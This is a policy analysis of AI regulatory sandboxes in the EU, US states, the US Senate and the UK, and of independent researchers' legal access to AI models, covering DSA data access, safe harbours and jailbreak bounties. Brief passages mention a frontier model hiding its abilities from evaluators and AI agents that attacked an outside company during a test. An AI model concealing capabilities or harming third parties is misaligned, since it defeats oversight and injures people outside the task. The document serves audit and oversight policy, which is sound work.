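Every EU member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed this deadline by a year. Spain has already run a pilot with twelve high-risk systems, which helped it write compliance guides.

Under Article 57, a company develops and tests its system for a limited time before release, following a plan agreed with the national authority. The plan can include tests on real users. If the system processes personal data, the data protection authority joins the supervision. Article 57 does not list what the company must reveal, so access to weights or training data depends on the plan.

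The legal relief is modest. The Act's requirements still apply, but authorities may not fine a company for breaching the Act if it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws only where the authorities responsible for them took part in the supervision and gave guidance. The company remains liable to anyone it harms.

Article 59 also lets developers of certain public-interest systems, such as those that detect disease, reuse personal data collected for another purpose. They must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. A company could therefore use a secure computer system inside a regulatory sandbox.

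When the company leaves the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did there, the results and the lessons. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take the report "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. The wording is odd, since an exit report might record failures. A sensible notified body would read it as permission to reuse good evidence while still weighing any failures.

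The Commission and the AI Board can see the report only if the company agrees, and it can be published only if both the company and the national authority agree (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). The Omnibus did not change these rules. National authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, or summaries of them, but these need not include the findings on individual products.

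The Omnibus also lets the AI Office open a sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. A chatbot whose provider also built the underlying model could qualify. But the sandbox is for systems, so the developer could not safely assume protection from the separate duties on the most capable models.

Sandboxes for other products may offer more relief. On 4 December 2026, The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* reported that member states had agreed on common principles under which a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The principles are a recommendation, so they do not alter the AI Act.

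### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

The American proposal goes much further. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let companies apply for waivers of federal agencies' rules so they could test AI products or offer them temporarily to consumers. In May 2026 Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2750*, listed no action on the bill since its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced.

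The US Congress' *SANDBOX Act* (2025) would put the Director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in charge of waivers. A company would tell the Director which rules it wanted waived, what benefits it expected, and how it would reduce the foreseeable risks. The agency responsible for each rule would have 90 days to decide, and could extend this once by 30 days. If it missed the deadline, the Director would presume that it had no objection. If it refused, the company could appeal to the Director, who could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

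Insurance Journal's *US Senator Cruz Proposes AI ‘Sandbox’ to Ease Regulations on Tech Companies* (2025) reports that Cruz told a Senate hearing a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that AI companies would still have to follow the same laws as everyone else. He is partly right, because the waivers would cover agencies' rules and guidance but not Acts of Congress, and consumers would keep their existing rights to sue. But many Acts have little practical effect until an agency writes detailed rules, and agencies could not enforce the rules they had waived.

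The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The think tank's description has some support in the bill's text. The Director could propose waivers that no company had requested and send Congress a yearly list of rules to repeal "for any reason". The House would then have two hours to debate the repeals.

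The bill offers auditors little. Companies would have to keep all records directly related to the test and show them to the Director on request. These records might include weights or training data, but the bill mentions neither. Companies would also have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and write three progress reports in the first two years, but nobody outside government would check these reports.

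The definition of risk is also narrow. "Economic damage" means "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which would not obviously include an unfair refusal of a loan. However, agencies would also consider unfair or deceptive trade practices.

The bill would not force participants to publish trade secrets. However, the Director would have to give Congress "all applicant, Director, and agency materials related to the Program" every year, and that provision has no rule for protecting secrets in those materials. A cautious company might therefore put as little as possible in its application.

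### Texas and Utah

Two American states have laws that provide for AI sandboxes. One is the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026 and put the Department of Information Resources in charge of the state's sandbox. A company can test a system there for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without a licence that state law would otherwise require. The attorney general cannot prosecute the company for breaking a waived rule, but the Act's own bans, such as the one on systems designed to encourage self-harm, still apply.

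Participants in the Texas sandbox report quarterly on their system's performance, its risks and user feedback. The department must keep trade secrets confidential and report to the legislature annually. The law does not require participants to show anyone their model weights.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy instead negotiates an agreement with each company. Under the 2024 law that created the scheme, an agreement initially lasts up to 12 months. It can reduce fines or give the company time to correct a breach before it faces a penalty. In January 2026 the office announced an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine.

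This check could easily miss a rare but dangerous error. Even if doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be about 1.2%.

### The UK's AI Growth Lab

The UK is planning a sandbox that could change the law for its participants, but has so far opened only an advisory one. In *AI Growth Lab* (2025), the UK's technology department (DSIT) proposed letting ministers suspend or modify particular regulations for closely supervised pilots. For example, UK rules make a registered professional responsible for interpreting each X-ray or other medical scan, so software cannot legally do the job alone, however accurate it is. A pilot could test whether this requirement is still necessary.

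Each participant would have a licence setting out its safeguards, and the Lab could stop a pilot at any time. DSIT wants some protections, including safety, consumer and workers' rights, to be "red lines" that no pilot could cross. It has not decided whether central government or individual regulators would run the sandboxes. The proposal also does not specify whether participants would have to reveal model internals or training data.

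These powers require legislation. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the UK government announced a Regulating for Growth Bill in May 2026 to create them, but did not announce a dedicated AI bill. In guidance published in July, the government still said it would seek the powers.

In the meantime, the UK government has opened an advisory lab for legal services. The government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026) lists four supporting bodies, including the regulator of solicitors and the data protection regulator. MLex's *Legal services providers get UK govt advisory sandbox for AI deployment* (2026) reports that the lab will take 10 to 12 participants for up to nine months. Participants will get coordinated advice, but the terms in the government's *AI Growth Lab* rule out funding, regulatory approval and any "safe harbour" from enforcement.

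### The regimes side by side

The table compares the sandboxes with the two main forms of assessment linked to the AI Act. "Unspecified" means the law or proposal does not settle the point.

| Regime and status | Who sees the system | Internals or training data | Others admitted | Protection of secrets | What the public sees | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act sandbox; due by August 2027 | National authority, sometimes with a data protection authority | Depends on the plan | Possible, but no right of entry | The Act's confidentiality rules | Annual reports; exit report only if company and authority agree | Advice, protection from fines, possibly faster assessment |
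| SANDBOX Act; proposed | White House office and agencies | Related records on request | Experts may advise agencies; no right to test | No forced publication by participants | Notices to consumers about the test and its risks | Waivers for up to ten years |
| UK regulatory sandbox; planned | The Lab or a lead regulator | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Lessons from pilots | Modified rules, perhaps permanently |
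| UK advisory lab; running | Four supporting bodies | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Advice only |
| Texas; in force | Department of Information Resources | No general requirement | No right of entry | Duty on the department | No duty to publish individual findings | Relief from licences and penalties |
| Utah; in force | Office of AI Policy and other agencies | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | State records law | No duty to publish a full assessment | Lower fines or time to correct breaches |
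| Notified body; compulsory for some systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | The notified body | Datasets where needed; model as a last resort | Authorities can check later | The Act's confidentiality rules | No duty to publish the assessment | A certificate it needs to sell the product |
| Code of Practice; voluntary, in use | Outside evaluators, unless an exemption applies; the AI Office receives a report | Both, "as appropriate" | Independent evaluators after release | Contracts and security protocols | Summaries where necessary; evaluators' own findings | A recognised way to show compliance |

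Every sandbox in the table is voluntary, but some companies must use a notified body, which has to decide whether to issue a certificate. An authority running an AI Act sandbox can suspend a dangerous test, but it does not have to conclude in its exit report whether the product is safe.

### An X-ray reader takes both routes

Suppose a company has software that looks for lung disease in chest X-rays and wants to sell it in the EU from September 2028. Medical-device law requires a notified body to assess the software. The company first spends a year in a national sandbox, where its plan allows it to test the software at two hospitals with a radiologist checking every scan.

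The software misses 3 of the 100 patients who have the disease, so the true miss rate is probably between about 0.6% and 8.5%. The authority helps the company document the system and improve its warnings to doctors. If the company had misunderstood part of the AI Act but acted in good faith, it would not be fined. The exit report records the tests and the 3% miss rate.

But the software has partly learned to recognise images from portable scanners instead of signs of disease, because most of the diseased patients in its training data were too ill to leave their beds and were scanned there with a portable machine. Both hospitals in the sandbox also use portable scanners for their sickest patients, so the test results look good. At a clinic that uses one fixed machine for everybody, the software would miss far more cases.

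The authority could discover this if the plan gave it the training data and it thought to look. The notified body is better placed because it has a right to see the relevant datasets. It could compare the scanners used for healthy and diseased patients, then demand a test at a clinic with only one scanner. If the software failed, the notified body could refuse the certificate.

The sandbox still saves work because the notified body can use the hospital results instead of repeating every test. In the UK, a regulatory sandbox could also let the software report scans without a radiologist and measure what happens, to test whether patients need the rule that requires one. Auditors have no power to suspend a rule in this way and can only find that a system breaks it.

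A sandbox would work less well for a frontier model suspected of hiding its abilities, because a trial with ordinary users would mostly show how the model behaves when it has no reason to use those abilities. The sandbox plan would have to include fine-tuning or other access to internals, which outside evaluators can already request under the Code.

### What financial sandboxes achieved

The strongest evidence about sandboxes comes from finance, where the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened an influential scheme in 2016. DSIT relies on this evidence in the case for the Growth Lab. It expects participants to receive 6.6 times more investment than they would without a sandbox, and says sandboxes can get products to market 40% faster. It cites a 2023 OECD report for both figures.

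DSIT's investment figure looks far too high as an estimate of what a sandbox causes. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, led by Giulio Cornelli, compared firms that entered the FCA's sandbox with firms that did not, and found that entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its probability of raising any capital by about 50%. A firm that would otherwise have raised £1 million would raise £1.15 million on the 15% estimate, but at least £6.6 million on DSIT's figure.

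Selection could explain much of this gap. In the FCA's first two rounds, 146 firms applied, the FCA accepted 50 and 41 were ready to test. Investors might well have preferred those 41 even without the sandbox, because the FCA looked for real innovation and a clear benefit to consumers. Cornelli and colleagues tried to account for such differences, so their estimate is more credible than a simple comparison. Still, no statistical method can account for every difference between firms that apply and firms that don't.

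The 40% figure compares FCA participants with firms that used the standard authorisation process, so selection may have affected it as well. DSIT also cites the figure as evidence for sandboxes that "make statutory modifications". The FCA can relax some of its own rules, but it cannot suspend an Act of Parliament, and much of its help is advice and restricted licences. The FCA sandbox's results are therefore better evidence for an advisory sandbox than for the new powers the government wants.

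None of these numbers measures whether a product was safe, or whether the regulator found faults that the firm had missed. A related American scheme suggests how regulatory relief can differ from an outside audit. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave Upstart, which uses machine learning to assess borrowers, a letter saying that it did not intend to take action against the company over certain fair-lending questions. Two years later the Bureau published results that Upstart had supplied, in which the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, at interest rates that were 16% lower on average.

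After an advocacy group raised concerns about discrimination, Upstart agreed to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model as an independent monitor. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. Its final report, published in 2024, said that it and Upstart could not agree on whether a less discriminatory model was workable. The Bureau's figures and the monitor's findings can both be true, since a model can approve more people overall and still treat groups differently. The public learned about the difference from the monitor, whose appointment was not part of the Bureau's scheme.

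The funding results probably apply fairly well to small AI companies, which also need to convince investors that regulators will allow their products. They are much less relevant to OpenAI or Anthropic, which can raise billions without a regulator's help. The comparison is even weaker for risk. A firm testing a payment app can limit the number of customers and compensate anyone who loses money, but OpenAI's agents attacked a company that had no part in their test.

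### Can sandboxes replace audits?

The best argument for sandboxes is that they reward openness. A company seeking a waiver has to persuade the regulator that its product deserves one, while a company under compulsory inspection has a reason to reveal only what the law demands. Officials also watch the product over months, often with real users, whereas an auditor may have only a few weeks. Regulators learn about the technology in the process, which should improve the rules for everyone.

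A sandbox can secure access only from companies that want what it offers. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS submission to AI Growth Lab call for evidence* (2026) predicts that the Growth Lab would make AI "somewhat easier" to develop or adopt without addressing the most significant barriers, such as a shortage of skills. Most frontier developers in the United States face few binding rules, so the SANDBOX Act would have little to waive and they have little reason to give access in exchange for relief.

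Voluntary entry can also make an industry look safer than it is. Suppose 20 out of 100 companies sell a product they know has a serious fault, and the other 80 sell sound products. If half of the sound companies apply to a sandbox, but only one in ten of the faulty ones, the regulator will find faults in 2 of 42 products, or under 5%, although the true share is 20%. The industry could instead look less safe than it is if companies apply because their products break safety rules, so results from volunteers are a poor guide to the companies that stayed out.

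Sandbox regulators may not be neutral either. The SANDBOX Act's stated purpose is to encourage AI development, jobs and economic opportunity. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK bill to create new sandboxes would also strengthen regulators' duty to consider growth, though "without undermining regulators' core objectives" such as safety. An official who has admitted a company to a sandbox, advised it and hopes to present the pilot as a success is poorly placed to judge its product independently.

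Sandboxes are better at preparing products for an audit, or testing whether a rule is necessary, than at replacing the audit. The AI Act mostly treats them this way, since going through a sandbox does not exempt a product from conformity assessment.

### Bringing outside auditors into a sandbox

A sandbox could produce an independent finding if the regulator let outside auditors in. None of the sandboxes in the table gives auditors a right to enter, but the AI Act comes closest. National authorities may involve others, and under Article 58 sandboxes should make it easier for groups including notified bodies, research laboratories and individual researchers to take part. An authority could then invite an evaluator to study a model's activations, if the company accepted that as part of the plan.

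In the UK, BILETA (2026), an association of specialists in law and technology, asked that the Growth Lab include safe harbours for researchers who attack high-risk models to find their weaknesses. This would reduce the researchers' legal risk, but they would still need the company or the Lab to give them access to the model's internals.

As a voluntary sandbox, the Growth Lab could give some evaluators access to models, but unless its design changes, it would not let a regulator examine a company that refused to take part. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of independent verification of safety claims as separate gaps in UK regulation.

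Casper and colleagues' secure research environments would provide the access that BILETA's request leaves out, but no legal relief for the developer. A regulator could combine access and relief in an auditing sandbox:

1. The company applies with a specific safety claim, for example that its model does not hide dangerous abilities.
2. The regulator chooses an evaluator with no recent ties to the company, and the plan lists the access it needs, such as fine-tuning and samples of training data.
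3. The evaluator works in a secure room or enclave.
4. The company gets protection from fines for faults that it discloses and corrects.
5. The evaluator publishes its conclusion, and the regulator settles disputes over redactions.

Protection for disclosed faults has a precedent in aviation. Pilots in the United States can usually avoid a penalty for accidentally breaking a rule if they report it within ten days, but not if the breach was deliberate or criminal. An auditing sandbox would need a similar limit, because otherwise a company could apply just before an investigation and get protection for a danger it had been hiding.

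The company would probably also want to withdraw if the early results were bad. METR's pilot in early 2026 let companies leave without the public finding out. A regulator could prevent this by publishing the name of every company it admits and reporting any that leave before the evaluator has finished.

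## Do independent researchers have a right of access?

A regulator would choose the evaluator in an auditing sandbox, and AI companies choose their own embedded evaluators. Most researchers who want to study AI models have no such invitation, but they may have one of three things that people loosely call access rights:

- **A right to data.** The law makes a company supply information, even if it would rather not.
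- **Protection for testing.** A researcher can test a product without the company suing them or closing their account.
- **A privilege.** The company gives access because it wants to, and can stop whenever it likes.

A researcher with full protection for testing may still see only what every customer sees, and one with a right to a dataset may still lose their account for trying to break a model's safeguards.

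### The EU's right to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to creating a right to data. It regulates online platforms and search engines, and its strictest rules apply to services with over 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to these services' data:

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
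| Examples | Public posts and comments | Data behind recommendations, results of experiments on users |
| Who qualifies | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without an institution | Researchers who also belong to a research organisation |
| Who decides | The platform | The regulator in the platform's EU country |
| Available since | 2023 | October 2025 |

Both routes are only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or public health. The procedure for non-public data comes from Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, and from a supplementary law, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025):

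1. **Application.** Researchers apply through an online portal. They must show that they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interests in the project, can keep the data secure and need this particular data to study a systemic risk. They also disclose their funding and promise to publish their results free of charge.
2. **Vetting.** The regulator in the platform's country has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the deadline and the method of access.
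3. **Objection.** The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously weaken the service's security or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request.
4. **Decision.** The regulator has 15 days to rule on the objection. It considers whether the platform has substantiated the danger, how likely and serious the harm would be, and how far the method of access already reduces it.
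5. **Mediation.** A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline, and its decision stands if mediation fails.
6. **Access.** The platform either sends the researchers the data or, if the regulator requires it, lets them study it in a secure environment that logs what they do.

Most AI companies decide for themselves what is too sensitive for an evaluator to see, whereas under the DSA a platform has to persuade a regulator. The delegated regulation's preamble adds that commercial considerations may justify safer methods of access but not automatic refusal. Platforms also cannot restrict standard analysis software unless the regulator's request allows it. The publishers who searched OpenAI's training data had no such guarantee.

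The procedure would take about 33 weeks if the vetting, objection and mediation each took the full time allowed. A platform can also go to court. Matheson, an Irish law firm, notes that a platform that disputes a researcher's entitlement to any data at all may need to use the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law. Irish law matters because many of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

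### What happened to the first applications

Before the scheme opened, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, surveyed researchers. Mason Hayes & Curran, another law firm, reports that 103 of them expected to make 602 applications in the first year. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the scheme opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

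*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites an EU official as saying that no researcher had obtained access by then. Regulators had still not approved any applications in September, according to a talk that month by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), from the same month, instead reports that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies algorithms, was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. But AlgorithmWatch's press release describes only a request for data on how many people still visit websites after reading the summaries. Vermeulen and Lemoine probably mistook this request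 for approved access.

In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their rejected application for TikTok data on paid political content during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened, and in February 2026 the Irish regulator told them that they had failed five of the seven conditions. They had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The regulator also wanted more detail on their independence, data security, choice of data and plans for publication.

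Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves, and say they applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. They warn that an application is a legal procedure rather than a grant proposal, so researchers need help from their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer. Needing this help will favour large universities, although the law treats all research organisations alike.

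It is too early to tell whether the lack of approvals is due to weak applications, overly strict regulators or ordinary delays in a new scheme. But a year after the scheme began, a researcher who needed data soon could not have relied on it.

### The fine against X

The route to public data has a longer record. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that €40 million of the fine was for obstructing researchers. Both work for organisations that promote data access, but they base their account on the text of the decision, which a US congressional committee published.

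For five months after the duty began, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. Three employees worked on them part-time, and X wrongly rejected researchers for being outside the EU or having no institution. Snurblog reports that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters.

X's terms of service also banned scraping (collecting web pages automatically). The Commission found that applying this ban to eligible researchers directly contradicted their right to data under Article 40. These researchers do not have to ask permission before they scrape, though X may block them until they show that they qualify.

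If a platform refuses access, researchers still have no quick remedy. The EU's fine against X came more than two years after the duty took effect, and Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, notes that X then had 90 working days to submit a plan for improving access. Suing might work better, but Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, says the EU's case law has not clarified whether individuals can enforce the DSA themselves. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give a nonprofit data on Germany's election, but the order was interim and did not settle the question for the EU.

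### ChatGPT and model internals

On 31 August 2026 the Commission placed ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules, classifying it as a search engine because it can search the web. It is the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*), so researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to get ChatGPT's data.

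The right may not cover all of ChatGPT. The search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI also has to assess. A researcher studying whether ChatGPT encourages self-harm would depend on this argument much more than a researcher studying how ChatGPT cites newspapers.

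The law does not say whether researchers could request model internals. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines "data", and that platforms prefer to read it as ready-made, anonymised statistics. The regulation's preamble lists examples of what researchers might request, without including weights or activations, but according to the preamble, that list is expected to change. The ratings below are inferences from the text, since no regulator has decided such a case.

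| Possible request about ChatGPT | Prospects | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Results of experiments with new search features | Good | The preamble lists tests of new features |
| Data on how it selects and cites news sites | Good | The DSA names media pluralism as a concern |
| Records of changes to its moderation systems | Fairly good | The preamble lists these too |
| Activations | Doubtful | They may not exist until someone runs the model and records them |
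| Weights | Poor | A leak would be very damaging, and few research questions require a copy |

Article 40 gives researchers a right to data that a company has, but not clearly a right to run experiments, which makes it difficult to use for obtaining activations. OpenAI could reply that it never recorded the activations a researcher wants, and the regulation allows for the possibility that requested data may not exist. The weights do exist, and researchers could use them in a secure environment without making a copy. But they would first have to show that they needed the weights to study a systemic risk, and the model's answers and the company's internal test results would often be enough.

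Regulators have a stronger right of access than researchers and can require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. A researcher who cannot get access to a model's internals might therefore achieve more by giving a regulator good evidence of a fault.

### Why testing can be risky

Researchers can learn a lot from a model that anyone can use, but the most useful tests often break the company's rules. To find out whether a chatbot will help someone make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it to, and to the company this looks the same as an attack. The company may close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

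The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act adds to the uncertainty. It bans accessing a computer "without authorization" or beyond what a person's authorisation allows. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database for an improper purpose had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a researcher with a valid account probably does not commit a crime just by sending prompts that the provider forbids. Opening a new account after a ban is riskier. Since 2022, the Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this doesn't stop a company from suing, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

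Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions. In 2024 it recommended against one for research into bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. It was not persuaded that Section 1201 was the obstacle, and attributed researchers' difficulties mainly to companies' control over accounts. An exemption would not have stopped companies from banning researchers.

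### Safe harbours and flaw disclosure

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow certain rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to make two such promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting faults. The second is a technical safe harbour, under which it would not suspend their accounts for such tests. Midjourney had banned one co-author, the artist Reid Southen, who had been testing whether its image generator reproduced scenes from films.

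One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies could let universities or other trusted organisations vet researchers, and could offer a fair way to appeal against suspension. A promise not to sue researchers is easier to make than a promise not to suspend their accounts, because a court can examine afterwards what someone did, whereas a company has to decide within hours whether to block an account that is asking about pathogens. Pre-registering researchers would help, but it would exclude people who have no institution to vouch for them.

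Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals:

- Researchers would use a standard report form that explains how to reproduce a fault.
- Companies would run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of fault and protect the people who report them.
- A shared centre would pass each report to every company the fault might affect.

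The centre matters because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Suppose a researcher finds such a prompt, tells one company and publishes it 90 days later. That company has had time to fix the fault, but five others with the same weakness learn of it only when the researcher publishes.

Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) that worked across many dangerous topics. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards, but it chose the participants and made them sign non-disclosure agreements. Google's 2025 reward programme for AI faults excludes jailbreaks. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, but it protects researchers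 only if a company adopts it.

In the same month, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending targeted safe harbours for researchers and auditors. Protection would depend on following established good practice, so an auditor who carelessly harmed someone would still be liable. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice promise not to retaliate against evaluators, which is broader than a bug bounty but applies only to those companies.

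### Access as a privilege

Companies also run programmes for researchers. Many use structured access, in which a researcher works with a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy. OpenAI's programme has offered up to $1,000 in credits to pay for queries, and Anthropic's has offered free credits for safety research. The credits make research cheaper, but mostly give researchers the same black-box access that customers have. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about 400 times OpenAI's maximum grant.

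Longpre and colleagues regard these programmes as a poor substitute for independent access, because the programmes are underfunded, include too few kinds of researcher and leave the company in charge. A company can reject a critic without explanation. Journalists, artists, researchers without an institution and people in countries the company does not serve may struggle to qualify. Anyone who hopes to renew their access also has a reason to soften criticism when reporting results.

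Deeper access is rarer still. Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant it through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are seldom public. The few evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have much better access than any academic programme gives, but they also depend on the companies' consent.

Researchers can download an open-weight model without asking permission and study its weights, activations and gradients, but usually not its training data. Much of the evidence about auditing methods comes from such models. However, a closed model may not have the same faults as an open one, and researchers cannot use an open model to test the safeguards that a company adds around its own closed model.

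### What US law adds

No current or proposed American law listed here would let an independent researcher demand to inspect an AI model:

| Law or bill | What it requires | Who can enforce it or inspect |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety policies and transparency reports, incident reports to the state, protection for whistleblowers | Attorney general |
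| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Published safety policies and incident reports within 72 hours | State authorities |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 | Federal evaluation of advanced systems, with code, training data and weights on request | Department of Energy |
| VET AI Act, proposed | Voluntary guidelines for outside assessment | Nobody, since the guidelines would not be binding |

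SB 53 helps outsiders indirectly. Developers must disclose how far they used third-party evaluators, so a company that used none must say so. Researchers can also compare a company's published promises with its behaviour and report any breach to the attorney general, but they cannot make the company show them the evidence. The narrow duty to report incidents also excludes some dangerous behaviour during evaluations, as Goyal and colleagues note.

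The federal evaluation bill would give the broadest access, but only to officials. It would let the government demand material that AI companies rarely show anyone, and would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for deploying a system in violation of the rules. California's AB 2013 also gives the public no right to inspect training data, only a summary of it.

Goyal and colleagues also mention federal proposals that would require frontier companies to undergo audits. This requirement would not in itself give researchers a right to conduct them. If a company could choose its auditor, it could still exclude researchers it dislikes, though it could no longer avoid scrutiny altogether.

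US senators have proposed a law closer to Article 40. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would have given approved researchers access to social media companies' data and protected some kinds of scraping. Congress did not pass it.

### Many researchers or a few evaluators?

Goyal and colleagues describe a range of possible systems, from a few embedded evaluators with deep access to many outside auditors with more independence but less access. A simple calculation shows what each side offers. Suppose 200 researchers test a chatbot through ordinary queries, and each independently has a 1% chance of finding a certain fault. The chance that at least one of them finds it is:

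1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

A single expert team with access to the internals might well be less likely to find the fault than 200 researchers who can only query the model, particularly if the fault appears only in a language that nobody on the team speaks. In practice the 200 would try many of the same prompts, so their combined chance of finding it would be lower than if their attempts were independent. If queries cannot reveal the fault, as when a model has a hidden ability that only fine-tuning would reveal, each researcher's chance is zero and adding more researchers does not help.

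The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access, so it makes sense to let many people run tests that expose few secrets and to limit how many see weights, training methods or unreleased models.

Broad access also makes results easier to check. Dozens of teams can repeat a test on a public model, but almost nobody can repeat METR's work inside Anthropic. Outsiders with ordinary accounts depend less on the company's goodwill than embedded evaluators do, and they often know more about particular harms, such as how a chatbot affects teenagers or answers medical questions in Romanian. Embedded evaluators, however, are much better placed to examine unreleased models, training records and the company's own monitoring.

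An outside researcher who found that a model behaved suspiciously could pass the prompts to an embedded evaluator, who could check the activations and training logs for a cause. At present this depends on the company's terms, which may bar the evaluator from looking outside an agreed scope or telling the researcher what they found.

A regulator could also admit a middle group of a few dozen academic teams to a secure environment, where they could fine-tune a model and read its activations. The procedure could be something like the DSA's, with the regulator, not the companies, choosing the teams and deciding disputes over trade secrets. But it would need to be much faster than the DSA's, because a company may already have replaced the model after eight months of vetting and objections.
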